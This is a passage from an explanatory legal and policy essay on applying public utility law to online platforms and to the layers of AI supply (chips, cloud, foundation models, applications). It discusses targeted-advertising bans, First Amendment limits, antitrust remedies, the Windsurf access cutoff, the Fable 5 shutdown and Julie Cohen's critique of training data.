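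They expect platforms to charge modest fees under the ban. They divided Facebook's annual revenue of about $55 billion by its 2.2 billion users and got $25 per user a year. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025 and about 3.58 billion daily users across its apps that December, which gives about $56 per user. The newer figure is not strictly comparable, because it includes Instagram and WhatsApp and counts only daily users.

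Average revenue per user differs greatly between countries. In the last quarter of 2023, after which Meta stopped publishing the figure, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific. A worldwide fee of $56 a year would be a bargain for a user in Chicago whom advertisers value highly, but a serious expense for many people in rural India. If half the users refused to pay, the rest would have to pay about $112 each to bring in the same revenue, for a network with half as many people on it.

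But a utility would not have to replace all that revenue. Meta's expenses in 2025 were about $118 billion, or $33 per user, including large investments with little connection to running a social network. Regulators could also require free or cheap accounts for poorer users, as New York does with broadband, but they would then be setting prices and would face the difficulties that Yoo describes.

Platforms could also match advertisements to the page instead of the person, and might never charge fees. They would then have much less reason to surveil users but would still have a reason to keep them scrolling. Rahman and Teachout's own historical example, the *New York Sun*, sold for a penny in 1833 and relied on untargeted advertisements, so it too needed a large audience. The ban is therefore easier to defend as a privacy measure than as a remedy for inflammatory content.

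The European Union has come closest to testing the idea. In 2023 Meta began letting Europeans choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements and accepting personalized ones. The European Commission decided that this was not a real choice under the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Meta later agreed to offer a free version with less personalized advertising.

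### The First Amendment

American platforms have a defense that gas companies lacked, because much of what they distribute is speech. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how large social networks moderate posts. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is Common Carriage a Good Framework for Social Media Platforms* (2022), the Texas law, which covers networks with more than 50 million American users, was among the first to describe itself as a common carrier law. The paper argues that such laws amount to price regulation because they change the quality of what users get, but the same reasoning would make every safety standard a form of price regulation.

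The constitutional objection is more serious. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, describes legislators using the common carriage label to try to avoid ordinary First Amendment scrutiny. *What's in a Name* (2023) argues that the label has no such effect. It holds that the only sound common-law basis for calling a company a carrier is an offer to serve everyone without individual bargaining, which social networks do not seem to make because they set rules about what people may post.

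The Supreme Court considered both state laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a balance of viewpoints it prefers. After *Moody*, a law that required Facebook to carry all political opinions equally in its main feed would probably fail. The Court left open how the First Amendment applies to services such as direct messaging, which look more like a telephone line.

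Rahman and Teachout had already argued that structural rules can protect free speech without telling a platform what to publish. They cite a 1945 decision that applied antitrust law to the Associated Press, a news cooperative that had made it hard for its members' competitors to join. They also cite the litigation over a rule requiring cable companies to carry local broadcasters. *Moody* leaves room for this approach. The majority distinguished the cable rule from Texas's law because Congress had wanted to keep local stations in business, whereas Texas wanted to change the mix of opinions on platforms.

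A firewall between Amazon's marketplace and its own brands should therefore be fairly safe. The advertising ban is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because advertising is speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to market drugs to them. Vermont's law singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message. A ban on all targeting by essential platforms would be broader, but it is uncertain whether that would save it. Rahman and Teachout say that the First Amendment objections need more work.

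### Platform law today

No federal statute treats Google, Amazon or Facebook as a public utility. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* observes that nobody has successfully applied utility law to a new industry in decades. The 2015 broadband rules are at most a weak counterexample, since they were short-lived. McNish notes that the government has instead pursued Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon under antitrust law.

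Antitrust courts can nevertheless order remedies that resemble Rahman's tools. After Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the Justice Department asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and to temporarily supply them with search results. Google may still pay to be the default search engine. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

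Mehta thus rejected something like a firewall but imposed a form of public obligation, which Google owes to rival search engines. Hotels and newspapers that depend on their place in Google's results gained no right to fair treatment, although they are the most vulnerable users under Rahman's theory. In November 2025, another judge declined to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, ruling that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that the company still held a monopoly.

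Europe's Digital Markets Act goes further by prohibiting gatekeepers from favoring their own services in rankings and requiring WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services that ask. Businesses can invoke these duties without first proving in court that a platform broke competition law.

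## Applying public utility law to artificial intelligence

Rahman's 2018 papers concern finance, broadband and online platforms. His account of scoring power that year covered software that rates job applicants, but it appeared four years before ChatGPT. Other scholars have done most of the detailed work of applying public utility law to AI. Their proposals often resemble his, but that does not mean he supports them.

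### Sitaraman's test

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". Electricity and water companies have legal duties. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), the Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman explains what those duties were for and how to decide whether they suit a new industry. He also co-wrote a 2022 textbook on what he calls "networks, platforms, and utilities".

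Public utilities usually supply an input into many other activities. They also tend to sell services, which customers cannot resell to each other. A railroad can therefore charge one farmer twice as much as another for the same trip. If a flour merchant tried this, the customer paying the lower price would soon start selling flour to the other.

Competition among such businesses is also limited, for one or more reasons. One firm or a few may be able to serve everyone efficiently, or the service may become more valuable as more people use it. Firms may have to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders. Or a supplier may have what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly, which is power over particular customers, either at the point of sale or because leaving would cost them too much.

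Sitaraman thinks lawmakers reasoned by analogy and never applied these features as a checklist. A business could qualify through a family resemblance to others already covered. His examples include blacksmiths who shod horses. A traveler with a lame horse presumably had to accept the nearest blacksmith's terms, but Rahman's test would probably exclude blacksmiths because a forge has few economies of scale.

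The two tests otherwise overlap considerably. Sitaraman's criterion of being an input into many activities is close to Rahman's necessity condition, and Sitaraman's limits on competition include Rahman's scale condition. Sitaraman's test better covers the case of a customer who chose freely among several suppliers and is now stuck with one. Rahman's test gives a company a clearer argument for being excluded, because failing any one condition is enough.

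Sitaraman reduces the problem of regulating AI to deciding which layers of its supply warrant regulation and which of utility law's tools suit each layer.

### The layers of AI supply

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes four layers of AI: chips, cloud computing (computing power rented from data centers), foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini) and the applications that run on them. Rahman has not made this analysis himself, so applying his conditions of scale, necessity and vulnerability to each layer extends his theory, and the results vary by layer.

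Cloud computing fits the public utility model best. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold roughly two-thirds of the market, according to Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025). Data centers are expensive to build, and even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these companies for computing power. A Federal Trade Commission investigation found that one large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve a model developer it had partnered with. Unlike Shepard in Milwaukee, cloud customers can choose among suppliers, but moving large amounts of data can be slow and expensive.

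According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's overview of its papers, Ramzanali's blueprint for the cloud includes neutrality, interoperability and, only if necessary, structural separation. In Rahman's terms, structural separation is a firewall. A March 2026 paper in the same series considers what Congress should do if AI investment collapses, and suggests turning stranded data centers into a public cloud.

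Chips are just as necessary, and their production is highly concentrated, but they are goods, so once Nvidia has sold a chip, the buyer can keep using it or resell it without Nvidia's continued approval. Buyers are vulnerable when they are waiting for the next generation of chips. Many of them are huge companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips of their own. A small AI company is more likely to rent chips than to buy them, so requiring cloud providers to treat customers fairly would probably help it more than imposing a similar duty on Nvidia.

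Most AI applications do not meet the scale criterion. About half the start-ups in two recent batches at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, were building AI applications, which suggests that entry is easy. Applications built into a service that already qualifies, such as the AI summaries at the top of Google Search, are an exception. Application developers matter here mainly because they are the customers that rules for the model layer would protect.

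### Foundation models

Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. A standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770 for these three companies alone. The 2023 federal merger guidelines classified markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

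The leader has changed, however, since the end of 2023, when OpenAI had about half the market. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that customers may face a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has monopoly power for a few months and uses it to gain lasting advantages. Rahman's theory gives this some support because he objects to unchecked power even when nobody has abused it yet. But OpenAI's loss of market share suggests that many customers could leave.

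The best evidence of vulnerability is Windsurf, a start-up with a popular AI tool for writing software. By April 2025 it had annualized revenue of $100 million, and its default model was a version of Anthropic's Claude. In May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, which competed with Windsurf's.

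Some of Windsurf's users left for rivals. OpenAI's purchase of the company never closed, Google hired its leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another company bought the rest. By late 2025 the product offered more than 20 models, and its default was again based on Claude. The cut-off damaged Windsurf but did not destroy it. Windsurf could still sell other companies' models, though not all its users wanted them.

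Ramzanali and Rajan would bar model providers from discriminating unreasonably among "similarly situated" users in access, speed, price or quality. Providers could still sell different tiers of service. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Wheeler also call for a ban on unjust discrimination.

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is less certain than they suggest, because Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as an independent customer. But if the rule let providers refuse to serve any rival, start-ups would lose its protection once they became serious competitors.

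A provider's power also extends to users who buy access through a reseller. In January 2026, press reports suggested that Anthropic had curtailed the use of its models by Elon Musk's company xAI, a customer of Cursor, an independent coding tool that buys access from Anthropic.

Open-weight models weaken the case for regulating this layer because anyone can download and run them. The weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training. A business with its own copy can keep using the model even if the developer later withdraws it, much as nobody can withdraw the email standard from one user. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models.

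The best open-weight models still trail the leading closed ones by some months, which matters in fields like coding, where customers want the strongest model available. Some licenses also restrict what large users may do. A business that runs a big model itself needs a lot of computing power, which it will often rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so open weights move part of its dependence from the model developer to the cloud provider. As open models catch up, the case for imposing duties on closed models weakens, while cloud providers remain just as strong a candidate for them.

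### Dangerous capabilities and the duty to serve

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block non-US citizens from its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon reportedly raised cybersecurity concerns, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, writes that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, including Americans. Businesses around the world lost a model they had built their work around because of a government order rather than a supplier's decision. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, that November.

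The shutdown is good evidence that businesses depend on frontier models, but it does little to support utility duties on developers. A duty to serve would not have kept Fable 5 running against a government order. As in Flint, the state held the power, so Rahman's concern that power be contestable suggests the need for a procedure to challenge the order. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) likewise warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend a developer's main product with little notice.

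A duty to serve might also seem to conflict with withholding dangerous capabilities. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), by Matt Huber and Holly Buck, opens its case for utility regulation with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. A company required to answer every paying customer's questions could make that danger worse.

The traditional duty to serve has always had limits. The Shepard court let the gas company set reasonable conditions, and a railroad can turn away a passenger carrying explosives. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule would have exceptions for unlawful activity, for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and for the AI efforts of adversarial nations.

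A commercial restriction presented as a safety measure is a harder problem. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, accepts Fable 5's limits on hacking and bioweapons but objects that Anthropic also restricted developers from using it to build competing language models. A regulator could tell these two kinds of restriction apart fairly easily. It would have more trouble with a developer that gave its least restricted model to a few large security companies and refused a small one, because the small company might really be riskier.

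Published criteria and a right of appeal would let applicants contest such refusals, as Rahman wants. For the most dangerous capabilities, the applicant should probably have to win the appeal before getting access, because a developer can compensate an applicant it wrongly refused, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

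### Cohen's objection

The Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen raises a different problem that would remain even if everyone had fair access. In her 2026 article *Public Utility for What?*, she agrees that wider access to data centers and computing power is worth having, but argues that public utility law deals poorly with how an infrastructure is configured and where its inputs come from.

A regional electric grid, for example, is a natural monopoly whether its power comes from coal, dams or sunlight. Utility regulators can ensure that every household gets a connection at a fair rate while power plants keep polluting the air. The federal limits on those emissions come from an environmental law, the Clean Air Act.

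Among AI's inputs, Cohen is concerned with training data. Social media companies built systems to identify posts that hold people's attention and spread, and these systems encourage more such posts. Developers train models on this material, along with advertising and text generated by other models. Cohen traces two faults to these sources, "simulation" (presenting fiction as fact) and "sociopathy" (producing amoral or antisocial content). A neutrality rule would give every start-up access to the same model on the same terms, but the model would still have these faults.

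It is hard to know how much of the problem comes from the data, because Cohen argues mostly from examples and does not compare models trained on different material. She also accepts that generative models will always carry some risk of inventing things. But her legal argument depends only on the choice of data making some difference, because access rules leave that choice to the developer.

Flint, which is Rahman's own example, supports her argument. The trouble there began with a change in an input, the city's water source, and equal access would have brought every household the same corrosive river water.

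In practice, utility regulation sometimes covers inputs. State commissions often review how electric companies plan to obtain their power, and many states require a minimum share from renewable sources. But legislatures had to add those requirements, and Cohen seems right that the basic model leaves such decisions to the companies.

She considers one of Rahman's remedies, the ban on targeted advertising that he proposed with Teachout. She calls it a very good idea for other reasons, but says it would not address the collection of behavioral data and would affect AI training only indirectly. Her reading is a little narrow, since Rahman and Teachout also want to stop essential platforms from relying on surveillance. But platforms with untargeted advertisements would still favor posts that kept people scrolling, and developers would still have years of older posts to train on.

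An ordinary corporate firewall would be less effective. If regulators separated Meta's AI business from Facebook, it would lose its privileged access to Facebook's data but could still collect much the same kind of material from the open internet.

Cohen would put the barrier around the data. Developers would have to disclose where their data came from and how they organized it. They would also have to keep engagement data, paid promotion and the output of coordinated fake accounts out of training, much as environmental law removes hazardous chemicals from supply chains. This could count as a firewall under Rahman's definition, because it separates a necessity from something that could corrupt it. But regulators can use his three conditions only to decide what to regulate, not to judge whether data is good.

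Someone would also have to write that standard and defend it in court. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out that Congress never properly regulated the data and cloud markets on which AI depends, and they call for a new expert agency. An agency would have to address the First Amendment, which Cohen deliberately sets aside. Developers could cite *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court's decision on prescription records, against limits on what they may use for training.

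Rahman's public option may answer Cohen better than his firewalls do. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue for public AI alongside utility-style regulation of private companies. Cohen also suggests research into publicly maintained datasets and cites libraries as a model. A public developer could train on carefully chosen material and publish its sources without first imposing a standard on anyone else. People could then compare its answers with those of private models, as Roosevelt's public power projects let them compare electricity prices. The comparison would be most useful if the public model were nearly as capable as the private ones, but a smaller, cleaner dataset might make that harder.
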